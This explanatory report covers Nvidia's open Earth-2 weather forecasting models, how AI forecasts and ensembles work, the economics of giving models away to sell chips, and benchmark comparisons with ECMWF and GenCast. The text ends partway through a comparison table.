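# Nvidia's open weather models and the demand for its chips

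## What did Nvidia release in January 2026?

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, develops Earth-2, a family of AI models and software tools for forecasting the weather. On 26 January 2026, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston, Nvidia announced three new Earth-2 models for anyone to download and run. One forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead, another forecasts storms over the United States for the next six hours, and the third turns raw observations into the starting point for a forecast.

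Nellis's Reuters report, *Nvidia unveils AI models for faster, cheaper weather forecasts*, described the models as part of a wider effort by Nvidia to supply open-source software that runs on its chips, for uses ranging from chatbots to self-driving vehicles. Nvidia's announcement likewise presented Earth-2 alongside its open models for AI agents, humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and biomedicine. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Launches AI Technologies to Aid Weather Forecasting* (2026) reported that the company wanted to make it easier for governments and businesses to build their own forecasting systems. In a technical post of the same day, Nvidia (2026) used a stronger word, "sovereign", for predictions that users "fully own and control". Mike Pritchard, who directs climate simulation research at Nvidia, described the goal more mildly in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes the Open Road in AI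 Weather Forecasting* (2026) as "not to force people into a particular way of working".

Only the global model and the storm model were ready to download that day. Nvidia promised the third model, which handles observations, for later in the year, though reports said all three had been released.

Each of these models is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values called weights. The observation model has about 330 million. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples. Running the trained network to produce output, in this case a forecast, is called inference and takes much less computation than training. An open model is one whose weights other people can download and run, although developers differ in what else they publish and in what their licences allow. Both training and inference involve enormous numbers of small calculations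 that a computer can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI, are well suited to this.

### How a forecast is made

A forecast begins with observations. Weather balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations measure temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at their own locations. Satellites record radiation, from which meteorologists can work out the state of the air below. The new observation model takes in about ten million values for every 24-hour window, according to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026). These include the slight bending of navigation satellites' radio signals as they pass through the atmosphere.

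These measurements leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and are not all taken at the same time. A forecasting model needs a value for every variable at every point of a regular grid at a single time. Data assimilation combines the observations into an estimate of those values. In the conventional method, a forecasting centre starts with its own latest short forecast and corrects it towards the new observations, giving more weight to whichever it expects to be more accurate. The result, which meteorologists call an analysis, supplies the initial conditions for the new forecast. Its accuracy matters because small errors at the start grow as the forecast runs. Nvidia says the conventional method takes hours on a supercomputer.

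The next step is the forecast itself. In numerical weather prediction, a computer, usually a supercomputer, solves the physical equations that govern the motion, heat and moisture of the air. It advances the whole grid a few minutes at a time until the end of the forecast, and a finer grid requires many more calculations. An AI weather model has learned from past weather which state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, so it can use the current state to produce the state some hours later (often six) without solving these equations. The user then feeds that result back into the model to get the next state, and repeats this out to day 10 or 15.

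This past weather data usually comes from ERA5, a public hourly reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting body. ERA5 covers the earth on a grid of about 30 kilometres and divides the atmosphere into 137 levels. ECMWF produced it by applying data assimilation, with a numerical model, to decades of observations. An AI model that learns from ERA5 therefore depends a good deal on numerical weather prediction, even if it never solves a physical equation itself.

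A single forecast can't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period that shows the range of possible outcomes. Each forecast, called a member, starts from slightly different conditions or includes some randomness. In numerical weather prediction, every extra member requires another full run of the model, which keeps ensembles small. Pritchard told Nellis that AI, once trained, is 1,000 times faster, and that insurance companies are running ensembles of around 10,000 members.

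Insurers want such large ensembles because their losses come from rare events. If a flood has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following from today's weather, an ensemble of 50 members would most likely not include it. An ensemble of 10,000 would include it about ten times, provided the model simulates rare events as often as they really occur.

The last step is to add local detail. Many global AI models use a grid with cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 kilometres at the equator, and most thunderstorms would fit inside one cell. Downscaling turns a coarse forecast into a finer local one. This is traditionally done by running a second physical model over a small region, and Axios' *New Nvidia model could bolster severe weather forecasts* (2024) explained that computing power has also limited this step. For the next few hours, forecasters also use nowcasting, which predicts fine local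 detail from the latest satellite and radar images. Speed matters more than physical completeness in a nowcast, because a warning about a storm half an hour away is of little use if it takes an hour to compute.

By the start of 2026, AI models rivalled the best numerical systems in forecasts of several days, but almost all of them still took their initial conditions from numerical weather prediction's data assimilation, as *HealDA* (Gupta, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) pointed out. Someone with a free model and a single GPU therefore still depended on a weather centre with a supercomputer. According to *WeatherNext 3*, by Google DeepMind's researchers, a model that starts only from an analysis also inherits the analysis's biases and cannot use observations that arrived after it.

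### The parts of Earth-2

Nvidia presents Earth-2 as a set of open models and tools for every stage of weather forecasting. The three models announced in January each have a product name and a separate name for the underlying design, and people use both names when writing about them.

Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation, or HealDA, produces the starting point for a forecast. It turns observations into an estimate of the current atmosphere on a global grid with points about 100 kilometres apart. Each point has 74 values for such things as wind, temperature and humidity at different heights. The user then converts the estimate to the finer grid that forecast models use. Nvidia says the calculation takes seconds on GPUs. That excludes the wait for data, because the model uses observations from up to three hours after the moment it describes. Conventional global systems also wait for observations,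 so the time HealDA saves is in computing.

Earth-2 Medium Range, or Atlas, makes global forecasts of more than 70 weather variables up to 15 days ahead. Each run from the same starting point produces a different ensemble member. FourCastNet 3, an older Nvidia model still in the family, also makes global ensemble forecasts, and Nvidia advertises it largely for its speed.

Two other models add finer detail. CorrDiff, the downscaling model, turns a coarse continental forecast into a fine regional one. Earth-2 Nowcasting, or StormScope, predicts what satellites and radar will show over the next six hours, at a resolution of kilometres. It learns directly from satellite and radar images, so it depends less on the earlier steps than the other forecasting models do. The January 2026 version covered only the contiguous United States, where Nvidia had trained it on data from the American GOES weather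 satellites.

The family also includes two pieces of software written in Python. Earth2Studio is an inference toolkit that fetches the starting data, runs a chosen model and stores the output. PhysicsNeMo is for training models or fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on one's own data. A national weather service might use Earth2Studio to try out a model as it stands, and PhysicsNeMo to adapt that model to its own country.

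Users don't have to adopt the whole set. The Earth2Studio toolkit runs models by other developers, including ECMWF's AIFS, Microsoft's Aurora and Google's GraphCast, so a forecaster could use it without running an Nvidia weather model. It can also fetch ECMWF's conventional analyses as a starting point. Nvidia designed HealDA's output to serve as initial conditions for AI models in general.

### From a digital twin to a family of open models

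The name Earth-2 is older than these models and originally referred to a planned supercomputer. In November 2021 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that the company would build the supercomputer to predict climate change. Nvidia said in a blog post that the machine would create a "digital twin" of the earth, a computer replica for studying the planet's future, in Omniverse, its 3D simulation platform.

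Huang argued that the machine was needed for finer resolution. Climate simulations of the time worked at 10 to 100 kilometres, he wrote, but simulating the clouds that reflect sunlight back into space requires a resolution of metres and millions to billions of times more computing power. He expected to close much of the gap by combining GPUs, neural networks informed by physics, and AI supercomputers. His subject was climate over decades, which he distinguished from weather. HPCwire's *Nvidia's Digital Twin Moonshot Saving Planet Earth* (2021) reported that Nvidia would pay for the whole machine. The company gave no details of the machine's design, size or location, and Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia plans most energy efficient supercomputer ever* noted that it also gave no date for switching it on.

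The project expanded to weather within months. Huang opened Nvidia's March 2022 developer conference with FourCastNet, the ancestor of FourCastNet 3. According to *NVIDIA moves to front of the AI pack* (Combs, 2022), Nvidia and several universities had trained FourCastNet on 40 years of weather data to predict catastrophic rainstorms up to a week ahead. Nvidia still presented it as a companion to the Earth-2 supercomputer.

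Two years later, Nvidia had shifted its emphasis from a machine to a service. On 18 March 2024 it announced Earth-2 as a "climate digital twin cloud platform" for simulating and displaying weather and climate (Nvidia, 2024). Mission Critical's *NVIDIA Announces Earth Climate Digital Twin* reported that customers would reach it through programming interfaces on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented computing service. Alongside AI, the platform included GPU versions of numerical models such as Germany's ICON.

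Nvidia then released new models more often. In August 2024 it published StormCast, an AI model for individual storms. StormScope, despite the similar name, is a separate, later model. Pritchard told Axios that AI could now compete with physics-based models at that scale; until then most of the progress had been in global forecasts. In June 2025 Nvidia announced cBottle (Climate in a Bottle), a generative climate model that heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting* mentioned alongside the January releases. Nvidia added FourCastNet 3 to Earth2Studio that August. In September an Nvidia Research post showed how to use FourCastNet to produce very large ensembles for studying extreme weather.

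Much of Earth-2 was therefore already open before the Houston meeting. The launch added three models, filled the most obvious gap in the chain, and put the old and new models under one label. It also completed a change in who provides the computer. In 2021 Nvidia planned to pay for one very large machine, and the 2024 platform ran on a service rented from Nvidia. In 2026 the company offered models for organisations to run "on their own infrastructure", so users must find their own GPUs. The digital twin survives in a smaller role. Nvidia's product page still shows city-scale simulations as part of a planetary twin, but below the models and the toolkit.

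### Releases since January

On 16 March 2026, seven weeks after the announcement, Nvidia released the weights of HealDA, its promised data assimilation model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A week later, NVIDIA's *Earth2Studio general release 0.13.0* added HealDA to the toolkit, which had gained Atlas and StormScope in the previous release on 27 January. With HealDA in the toolkit, users could produce a 15-day global forecast from observations using only open Nvidia models.

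The chain can produce a forecast without running conventional data assimilation each time, but it still depends on that method's past results. Nvidia trained HealDA to reproduce ERA5, which was made with conventional data assimilation, from observations for the years 2000 to 2021 in an archive of the American weather agency NOAA.

The European version of the nowcasting model followed on 27 July 2026. Abbas, Harrington and colleagues had argued in *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations* that the method would carry over to other regions, including countries without strong regional forecasting programmes, because it relies on satellite images available worldwide. The new version uses images from Europe's Meteosat Third Generation satellites. According to NVIDIA's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026), the package contains one model for Europe and another for a much larger area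 that includes the Middle East and Africa. Both predict a new image every ten minutes, at a resolution of two kilometres directly beneath the satellite and coarser towards the edges.

The European models have a narrower output than the American one. They predict 16 channels of satellite imagery but no radar, so forecasters have to estimate rainfall from the predicted clouds or get it from another source. The training data also cover only 19 months, from November 2024 to May 2026, whereas global models can train on decades of ERA5 data.

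Nvidia has also revised the global model, Atlas. The January package contained one version, but by September 2026 NVIDIA's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* described two, with the same architecture and different training. The new version is trained to reduce the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of error for ensembles. It runs much faster because it produces each step of the forecast without the repeated refinement that the original requires.

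In October Nvidia engineers and Earthmover, a company that sells cloud storage for scientific data, described a demonstration they had built for Nvidia's conference in Berlin. It used the European nowcasting model to turn incoming Meteosat images into forecasts for the next two hours. Besides running the model, a working system has to download observations as they arrive, decode them, convert them to the right grid, move the results to where people can reach them, and turn those results into maps or other products. The engineers found that moving data was often a major cause of delay. They reduced it by fetching only the data the model needed and sending results to storage while the GPU was still computing.

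## Why would a chipmaker give weather models away?

Nvidia gives away its Earth-2 weather models and earns its money from the processors that many users will need to run them. Economists call products that are used together complements, and the theory of complements is the usual explanation for why a company would pay to develop a product and then give it away. The theory applies only under certain conditions, though, and Nvidia's staff also give largely unrelated reasons for releasing open models.

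### How a free product sells another one

Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, usually because people use them together. They are substitutes if a higher price for one raises demand for the other, as when beef becomes more expensive and people buy more chicken. Economists measure both effects with the cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales of one product divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes.

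An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to a free model. Running its own ensemble forecasts would save an electricity company $100,000 a year, but the hardware would cost $80,000 a year and a licence for the model another $40,000. The total of $120,000 is more than the forecasts are worth, so the company buys neither. If the model is free, the company buys the hardware and gains $20,000 a year. If the chipmaker keeps 75 cents of each dollar of hardware sales after paying to make the product, it earns $60,000 a year from a customer it would not otherwise have had. (The real figure for Nvidia was 74.8 cents in the quarter to October 2026.)

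Charging even a small fee for the model can reduce the chipmaker's profit. At $15,000 the electricity company would still buy, and the chipmaker would earn $75,000 instead of $60,000. But suppose a second company would save only $85,000 a year from the forecasts, so it buys the hardware if the model is free and buys nothing if the model costs $15,000. The chipmaker then earns $120,000 from the two companies with a free model and $75,000 with a paid one. The more profit a chipmaker makes on the hardware, the more it loses with each customer that a licence fee drives away.

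A chipmaker also has reason to worry about what other companies charge for models. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot studied two monopolists whose products the customer needs together, such as the copper and zinc in brass. He found that their combined price is higher than a single owner of both would charge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip and a model cost nothing to make, and that the number of buyers is 120 minus the combined price in dollars. A single owner earns the most by charging $60 for the pair, which brings in $3,600 from 60 buyers. Two separate sellers charge $40 each, because neither takes account of the sales the other loses when it raises its price. At the combined price of $80 there are only 40 buyers, and each seller earns $1,600. If someone releases an equally good model for free, the chip seller can charge $60, sell to 60 buyers and earn the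 whole $3,600.

The software developer Joel Spolsky turned this into business advice in *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 post on his blog, Joel on Software: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditize a product is to get many competitors selling indistinguishable versions of it, which pushes its price down as far as it can go. Spolsky's examples include IBM, which built its personal computer from standard parts and published how they connected. Other firms could then make memory cards and hard drives for it, and cheap add-ons increased demand for the computer. He used the same reasoning to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write open-source software.

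*Commoditize Your Complement*, an essay in the series *Laws of Tech*, presents the strategy as an alternative to vertical integration, or owning every layer of a product. A company can instead dominate one layer and encourage so much competition in the next that no monopolist can emerge there. On this reasoning, Nvidia needs good weather models to be plentiful and cheap, even if its own isn't the most popular. That would explain why its Earth2Studio toolkit also runs other developers' models.

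Because of those other models, forecasters could already get a global AI model for free before January 2026. Another free model can still add something, partly because the licence fee is only part of the cost of using one. Spolsky pointed out that economists count the total price of a product, including the time it takes to set it up, retrain staff and convert existing work. A weather service has to fetch data in the right format, check the forecasts against its own records and perhaps retrain the model for its region. Nvidia's toolkit and training recipes reduce this work, and may matter more to a small weather service than the weights do.

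Spolsky also warned that software companies can easily make hardware interchangeable, but hardware companies find it very hard to do the same to software. He asked why the makers of video chips, which were then Nvidia's main product, didn't try to commoditise games, and answered that someone who wants to play a popular game won't accept a different one. Weather models are easier to swap than games because many of them were trained on the same ERA5 data, they predict much the same variables, and one toolkit can run them side by side. Switching still takes work, since a forecaster has to test a new model before relying on it.

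### What the argument needs

For the gift to pay, the free model must bring in users who would not otherwise have come. Those users must need more computing than they would have bought anyway, and the giver must win enough of the extra spending to cover the cost of the gift. These three conditions fit into one formula:

*gain = users × share who are new × extra hardware spending per new user × giver's share of that spending × profit margin − cost of the model*

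In another invented case, 1,000 organisations use a free model that cost $6 million to develop. One in five is a new customer for this kind of computing and spends $80,000, for a total of $16 million. The chipmaker receives 80% of that, or $12.8 million, and three quarters of its share, $9.6 million, is profit. After subtracting the cost of the model, it gains $3.6 million. If only one user in ten is new, the profit before that cost halves to $4.8 million and the chipmaker loses $1.2 million. Because these factors are multiplied together, a very low value for any one of them is enough to make the gift a loss.

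The share of new users is hard to observe. A university group that switches from Google's GraphCast to Nvidia's Atlas on GPUs it already owns adds nothing to chip sales. A national weather service that buys its first GPUs to run Atlas might add a great deal. Both would look the same in download counts.

Weather forecasting doesn't easily meet the second condition, because AI forecasts take far less computing than conventional ones. If the thousandfold increase in speed that Pritchard described to Nellis meant a thousandth of the computing, an insurer's ensemble of 10,000 members would take as much computing as ten conventional forecasts, or a fifth of what a conventional ensemble of 50 members takes. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of model run on different machines, but it suggests that a forecaster that switches to AI must make far more forecasts to keep its computers as busy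 as before.

Nvidia could still gain when a forecaster switches to AI. Most weather centres run their conventional models on general-purpose processors (CPUs), and AI moves the work to GPUs, which Nvidia sells. A forecaster might therefore spend less on computing overall but more with Nvidia. The gain is clearer when an organisation starts running its own forecasts for the first time, because it had no earlier spending to cut.

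Two of Spolsky's examples show that a company can make a complement cheap and still fail to profit. Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s to sell the software that runs websites. The browser spread, but the server software did poorly, and AOL Time Warner dropped it after buying the company. Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, promoted the programming language Java, whose programs run on any make of computer. Spolsky thought this was a blunder because it made Sun's own computers easier to replace. A weather model that ran equally well on every company's chips would likewise make Nvidia's chips easier to replace.

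### The wider programme and what it costs

Earth-2 is one of Nvidia's families of open models. In the January announcement, Nvidia compared it to five others, each a foundation for developers in a different field. Nvidia has since added to most of them, including in the releases it announced on 1 December 2026.

| Family | Field | What the models are for |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | AI agents | Language models that reason, write code and carry out office work. The next one, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. |
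| Cosmos | Physical AI | Simulating the physical world, as a basis for systems that act in it. |
| Isaac GR00T | Humanoid robots | Learning skills from human demonstrations and transferring them between robot bodies. The latest version builds on Cosmos. |
| Alpamayo | Autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars and, in a new version, machines for farms, mines and building sites. |
| Clara | Biomedicine | Biological and medical research. Nvidia also offers biology models under the name BioNeMo. |

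Nemotron gets the most attention and probably the most money. More than 500 technical staff work on it, according to Interconnects' January 2026 interview with one of the three vice-presidents in charge, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Nvidia publishes Nemotron's training data and methods as well as its weights. In November 2026 it extended the project to scientists, the audience closest to Earth-2's, with a chemistry dataset and instructions for building specialised research agents. Across all fields, Nvidia had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the Hugging Face website by September.

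The most often quoted cost of Nvidia's open models is $26 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would spend this sum over five years to build them. It cited a filing with the US financial regulator and said Nvidia executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* described the same sum as commitments to buy cloud computing. Nvidia could use rented computers for other research too, so it is safer to treat the $26 billion as an upper limit than as a budget for open models.

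The sum is an upper limit, but Nvidia could afford all of it. Spread evenly, it comes to $5.2 billion a year. In its quarterly report (2026), Nvidia reported spending $6.3 billion on research and development in the three months to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. At that rate, open models would account for about a fifth of its research and development spending. None of these figures shows spending on Earth-2 separately, but its models are smaller and cheaper to train than Nemotron. Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of its generation, has 31.6 billion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as HealDA.

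Nvidia has also spent on companies that develop or distribute open models. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, where it publishes the Earth-2 weights, for $12.93 billion. The purchase had not closed by mid-November and would be Nvidia's second largest, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch reporting. Nvidia also committed $6 billion to a non-exclusive licence for the technology of Poolside, a start-up that makes open models for programming. That figure may be inaccurate, because it comes from Le Fil IA's *Le départ de Jensen Huang jette un doute* (2026), an AI-written summary of another TechCrunch article.

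Besides releasing free models, Nvidia builds demand by buying shares in its partners and customers, which costs more. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that the company spent more than $70 billion on such shares in its last fiscal year. Critics call some of these deals circular because Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips.

### The evidence on Nvidia's motive

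In his coverage of Earth-2, Nellis reported that Nvidia aimed to replace slow and expensive weather simulations. Pritchard, the only Nvidia employee he quoted, talked about insurers and extreme events. Nellis also wrote of Nvidia's push to provide open-source software "powered by its chips", but that phrase describes what the software runs on. He did not report that the purpose was to sell more chips, as the complements argument would suggest.

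In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that it had sped up its releases of open models, such as Nemotron and Cosmos, "in support of market development". Market development means finding new customers and uses for what a company sells. On a website about its open-source work, Nvidia says that open source is fundamental to making accelerated computing "broadly accessible and usable across industries". Accelerated computing uses specialised processors such as GPUs, so the stated purpose is to spread the use of the kind of product that Nvidia sells.

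Bryan Catanzaro, the vice-president in the Interconnects interview, said more bluntly that Nvidia's support for open AI is "a business decision" rather than charity. Whenever AI grows in any direction, he said, Nvidia has an opportunity to grow with it, though this is "not automatic" because the AI market is becoming more diverse. He also said Nvidia can publish more than other developers do because it makes its money from the systems that run models, while many of them need the model itself to bring in money.

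Catanzaro's interviewer, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggested that Nvidia also gains an advantage over rivals such as AMD if researchers do most of their work on its GPUs. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not trying to prevent competition, though he called the company "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers. As a precedent, he described how Nvidia began promoting CUDA, its programming platform, to universities in 2006. Nvidia's chief scientist came to Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a graduate student, and suggested that he try it. Catanzaro rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about fifteen minutes and found that it ran 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor. A few years later, other academics used GPUs to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. The story shows how much a company can gain by giving researchers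 free tools, but it is a single case, which Catanzaro chose knowing how well it had turned out.

Nvidia's top executives have emphasized public benefit more. When Nvidia announced the Hugging Face deal, Jensen Huang, then still chief executive, wrote that open models let universities, businesses and public institutions build on advanced AI without training every model themselves. He promised that developers on the site would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. On an earnings call in November, as IT168 reported, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia wanted every country, company and industry to be able to build its own intelligence. She also said that open models were speeding up the adoption of AI, citing a 35-fold increase in a year in the weekly volume of text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. She presumably told investors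 this because faster adoption increases demand for computing.

Most of these remarks concern language models. They apply less directly to weather models, through Nvidia's habit of presenting its model families as one programme. At Nvidia's Washington conference in December 2026, Kari Briski, its vice-president for open models, listed Earth-2 among those families and weather prediction among the uses of open models. According to *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命* (杨, 2026), Nvidia compares open models to CUDA-X, its collection of software libraries for GPUs. Such libraries save customers work and make the processors more useful. If Nvidia sees Earth-2 the same way, it regards the weather models as part of what makes its hardware worth buying.

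Outside commentators more readily cite a commercial motive, and often also lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to leave. The Decoder described the $26 billion as a way to keep developers tied to Nvidia's hardware and as a response to the success of Chinese open models. AI Productivity compared the strategy to selling razors cheaply and making money on the blades. Estrada (2026) calculated in Fortune that Nvidia was paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and concluded that it was buying a strategic position. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) left open whether Nvidia would use the site to steer developers towards its products. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, noted that the company was urging customers to run models locally while prices for rented GPUs were falling in Asia.

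These writers are reasoning from Nvidia's incentives. They may well be right, but they claim more than Nvidia does. Nvidia's executives say open models enlarge the market and the company expects to benefit. Lock-in would mean the models also make it harder for customers to choose another company's chips, and Nvidia denies that this is the aim.

### Other reasons to build the models

Catanzaro ranked another reason above market growth. He told Interconnects that Nemotron's main purpose is to help Nvidia learn what its future chips must do. A GPU is fast because its designers chose to speed up some kinds of calculation and neglect others, and they must make those choices long before the chip goes on sale. They need to know, for example, how few digits a network can use for each number without losing accuracy, or how much of a calculation it can skip. Customers know some of the answers, which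 are expensive to work out, but guard them closely, so Nvidia trains its own large models to find out. Briski made the same case to Big Technology, adding that the lessons apply to storage and networking as well as to the GPU. In *Nemotron's Open Secret*, Nvidia calls developing chips, software and models together "extreme co-design".

This is a good reason to build models but a weaker reason to give them away, because Nvidia could learn most of these lessons in private. Publishing the models also lets it learn from outsiders who use them in ways it didn't think of. Nvidia can learn less about the largest AI systems from weather models than from language models, which are much larger. But weather models put unusual demands on a computer, and a company that sells whole systems can learn from problems such as the data delays in October's nowcasting demonstration.

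Recruitment may also play a part, since researchers like to publish and a company that lets them can offer more than pay. Catanzaro said that everyone at Nvidia is in effect a volunteer, because people in the field can easily change jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that a shortage of talent, not money, is holding back American open models. Lambert himself thought that the best people join whoever leads a movement. Neither was writing about weather, and Nvidia does not give recruitment as its reason for Earth-2.

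A scientific reputation is more obviously useful in weather forecasting, because public weather services employ scientists who will want to examine a model's methods before they rely on it for warnings. Nvidia published a research paper on each of the January models, and the open weights let a weather service test the results itself. A good reputation plausibly helps Nvidia even if the service never adopts an Earth-2 model, because weather services also buy supercomputers, though the benefit would be very hard to measure.

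Lambert argued that Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because they help keep power over AI from concentrating among a few of its largest customers. Some of the biggest buyers of AI chips, including Google, also design their own. Only a very large buyer uses enough chips to justify the cost of designing one. If a few companies end up running most of the world's AI, they will have both the means and the incentive to replace Nvidia's products. Thousands of smaller organisations running open models themselves would have to buy or rent chips from someone else.

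Weather forecasting suits this strategy, though it is a small market. Insurers, energy companies and national weather services are unlikely to design AI processors, and many governments would prefer not to depend on a foreign company's forecasting service. Nvidia's talk of "sovereign" predictions is aimed at such customers. Having more buyers would also help Nvidia, even while chips are scarce. In November 2026 Lambert wrote that start-ups serving open models were struggling to get enough chips because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, a new customer adds little to this year's sales, but it makes Nvidia less vulnerable if a large customer later switches to chips of its own design.

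Huang, the programme's main champion, resigned on 12 November 2026 over his personal conduct, and Kress became interim chief executive. It will soon become clearer how much of the programme depended on him. Lambert called open models one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and expected their funding to run out, though he thought Nvidia still had a financial interest in them. The Financial Times, in a report summarised in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), also saw a risk to open models. Kress restated the company's commitment five days after the resignation, and the new models followed on 1 December, though Nvidia must have begun work on them well before Huang left. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concluded that the company had shown it could carry out existing plans but not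 who would decide what comes next. If open models sell enough chips to pay for themselves, or if Nvidia learns enough from them about designing chips, Huang's successor has good reason to keep funding them.

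## How do the Earth-2 models work, and how accurate are they?

Nvidia's free weather models can bring it new customers only if their forecasts are reliable. In the company's tests on past weather, its global models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and its storm model beat a leading American storm model for the first few hours. Forecasts that started directly from observations, without a weather centre's analysis, were still up to a day behind ECMWF's in accuracy.

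### How Atlas makes a forecast

Atlas, the design behind Earth-2 Medium Range, describes the atmosphere with 75 variables, such as wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels. Each variable has a value at every point of a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points, a quarter of a degree apart. That makes almost 78 million numbers for a single moment, which is too many for a large transformer to process at a reasonable cost. (A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, splits its input into pieces and calculates how much each piece should influence the others.) Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, therefore made the prediction on a coarser grid and restored the detail afterwards:

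1. Atlas takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and shrinks both to a grid of 181 by 360 points, one degree apart. It does this by simple interpolation and keeps about a sixteenth of the numbers.
2. A transformer with 2.4 billion weights uses the two coarse states to predict how much each value will change over the next six hours.
3. A decoder, which is another transformer with 1.8 billion weights, combines this coarse change with the current state at full resolution. Its output is the change at full resolution.
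4. Atlas adds the change to the current state to get the atmosphere six hours later, then repeats the process from there. Sixty rounds make a 15-day forecast.

Shrinking the grid loses little useful information, because features smaller than about 70 kilometres are mostly unpredictable six hours ahead. The decoder also receives the full-resolution state, which still contains much of the fine detail, and its errors are typically a tenth of the transformer's. Kossaifi and colleagues also tried training a network to do the compression, as is usual in image generation. The resulting forecasts were competitive for the first 12 hours, but their errors then grew faster.

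To account for uncertainty, Atlas produces one plausible change at random each time it runs, rather than an average of the possible changes. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average would be a weak storm spread over both paths, which is not a realistic forecast.

The most accurate version of Atlas does this with a method called stochastic interpolants (SI). During training, the researchers mix the current state, the change that actually followed and random noise, in proportions that depend on a number *t* between 0 and 1:

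*mixture = α(t) × current state + β(t) × change + σ(t) × noise*

The mixture shifts from the current state alone at *t* = 0 to the change alone at *t* = 1. The transformer learns which way to move the mixture at each point in between. To make a forecast, Atlas starts from the current state and follows these directions in small steps, adding fresh noise along the way, until it reaches a plausible change.

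Kossaifi and colleagues built two other versions on the same transformer design. One, called EDM, is a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. The other, called Atlas-CRPS after the score the researchers trained it to minimise, takes random numbers as an extra input and produces the change in a single pass, which makes it about 28 times faster than the SI version.

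### How to score an ensemble

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far an ensemble is from what happened, while giving it credit for showing uncertainty:

*CRPS = average error of the members − ½ × average difference between two members picked at random*

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 22°C. An ensemble of three members that all predicted 19°C has an average error of 3 degrees and no spread, so its CRPS is 3. Members of 17, 19 and 21°C have the same average error, but their spread lowers the score to 2.1. With members of 9, 19 and 29°C, the score would be 3.2, because the error increases more than the credit for spread. In these calculations, the two members picked at random may be the same one. The Atlas test uses a variant that corrects for ensemble size. For a single forecast, CRPS is the size of the error.

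Researchers calculate CRPS separately at each location and then average it, so a good score doesn't guarantee a realistic weather map. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a perfect ensemble whose members are shuffled independently at every point. Each map would become a meaningless patchwork, but the CRPS would not change. Researchers therefore also check whether the maps contain realistic amounts of large and small detail.

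Another check compares an ensemble's spread with the error of its average forecast. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the two are about equal. If the spread is smaller, the ensemble is overconfident and the actual weather will fall outside its predicted range too often, which would be a serious problem for an insurer.

### Atlas against ECMWF and GenCast

Kossaifi and colleagues trained Atlas on ERA5 data for 1980 to 2019 and tested it on 2020. They ran a 56-member ensemble for 15 days from each of 28 start dates spread over the year and compared the results with ERA5.

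All three versions did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For winds near the surface, the improvement in CRPS was close to 50% at the start and stayed above 10% for the first six days. The models kept some advantage on most variables for the full 15 days. The main exception was the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, which meteorologists use to follow large-scale weather patterns. The advantage there disappeared after about 12 days.

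Almost no forecasting has taken place at the start, so the 50% figure can't measure forecasting skill. Atlas starts from ERA5 and is scored against it, whereas ECMWF's ensemble starts from a different analysis. The choice of reference can matter a lot. When Gupta and colleagues scored ECMWF's one-day ensemble forecasts of surface air temperature for 2022, the CRPS was 0.41 degrees against ERA5 but 0.30 against ECMWF's own analysis. The Atlas results are more informative several days ahead, when forecast errors are much larger than the differences between analyses.

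The comparison with GenCast, a 2024 AI ensemble model from Google DeepMind, is fairer. GenCast was also trained on ERA5, and Kossaifi and colleagues ran its published weights from the same starting conditions as Atlas.

| Version of Atlas | Time for a six-hour step on one A100 GPU | CRPS compared with GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 94 seconds | Better for about seven days, then no clear difference |
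| EDM | 88 seconds | About equal, but worse for the height of the 500 hPa surface |
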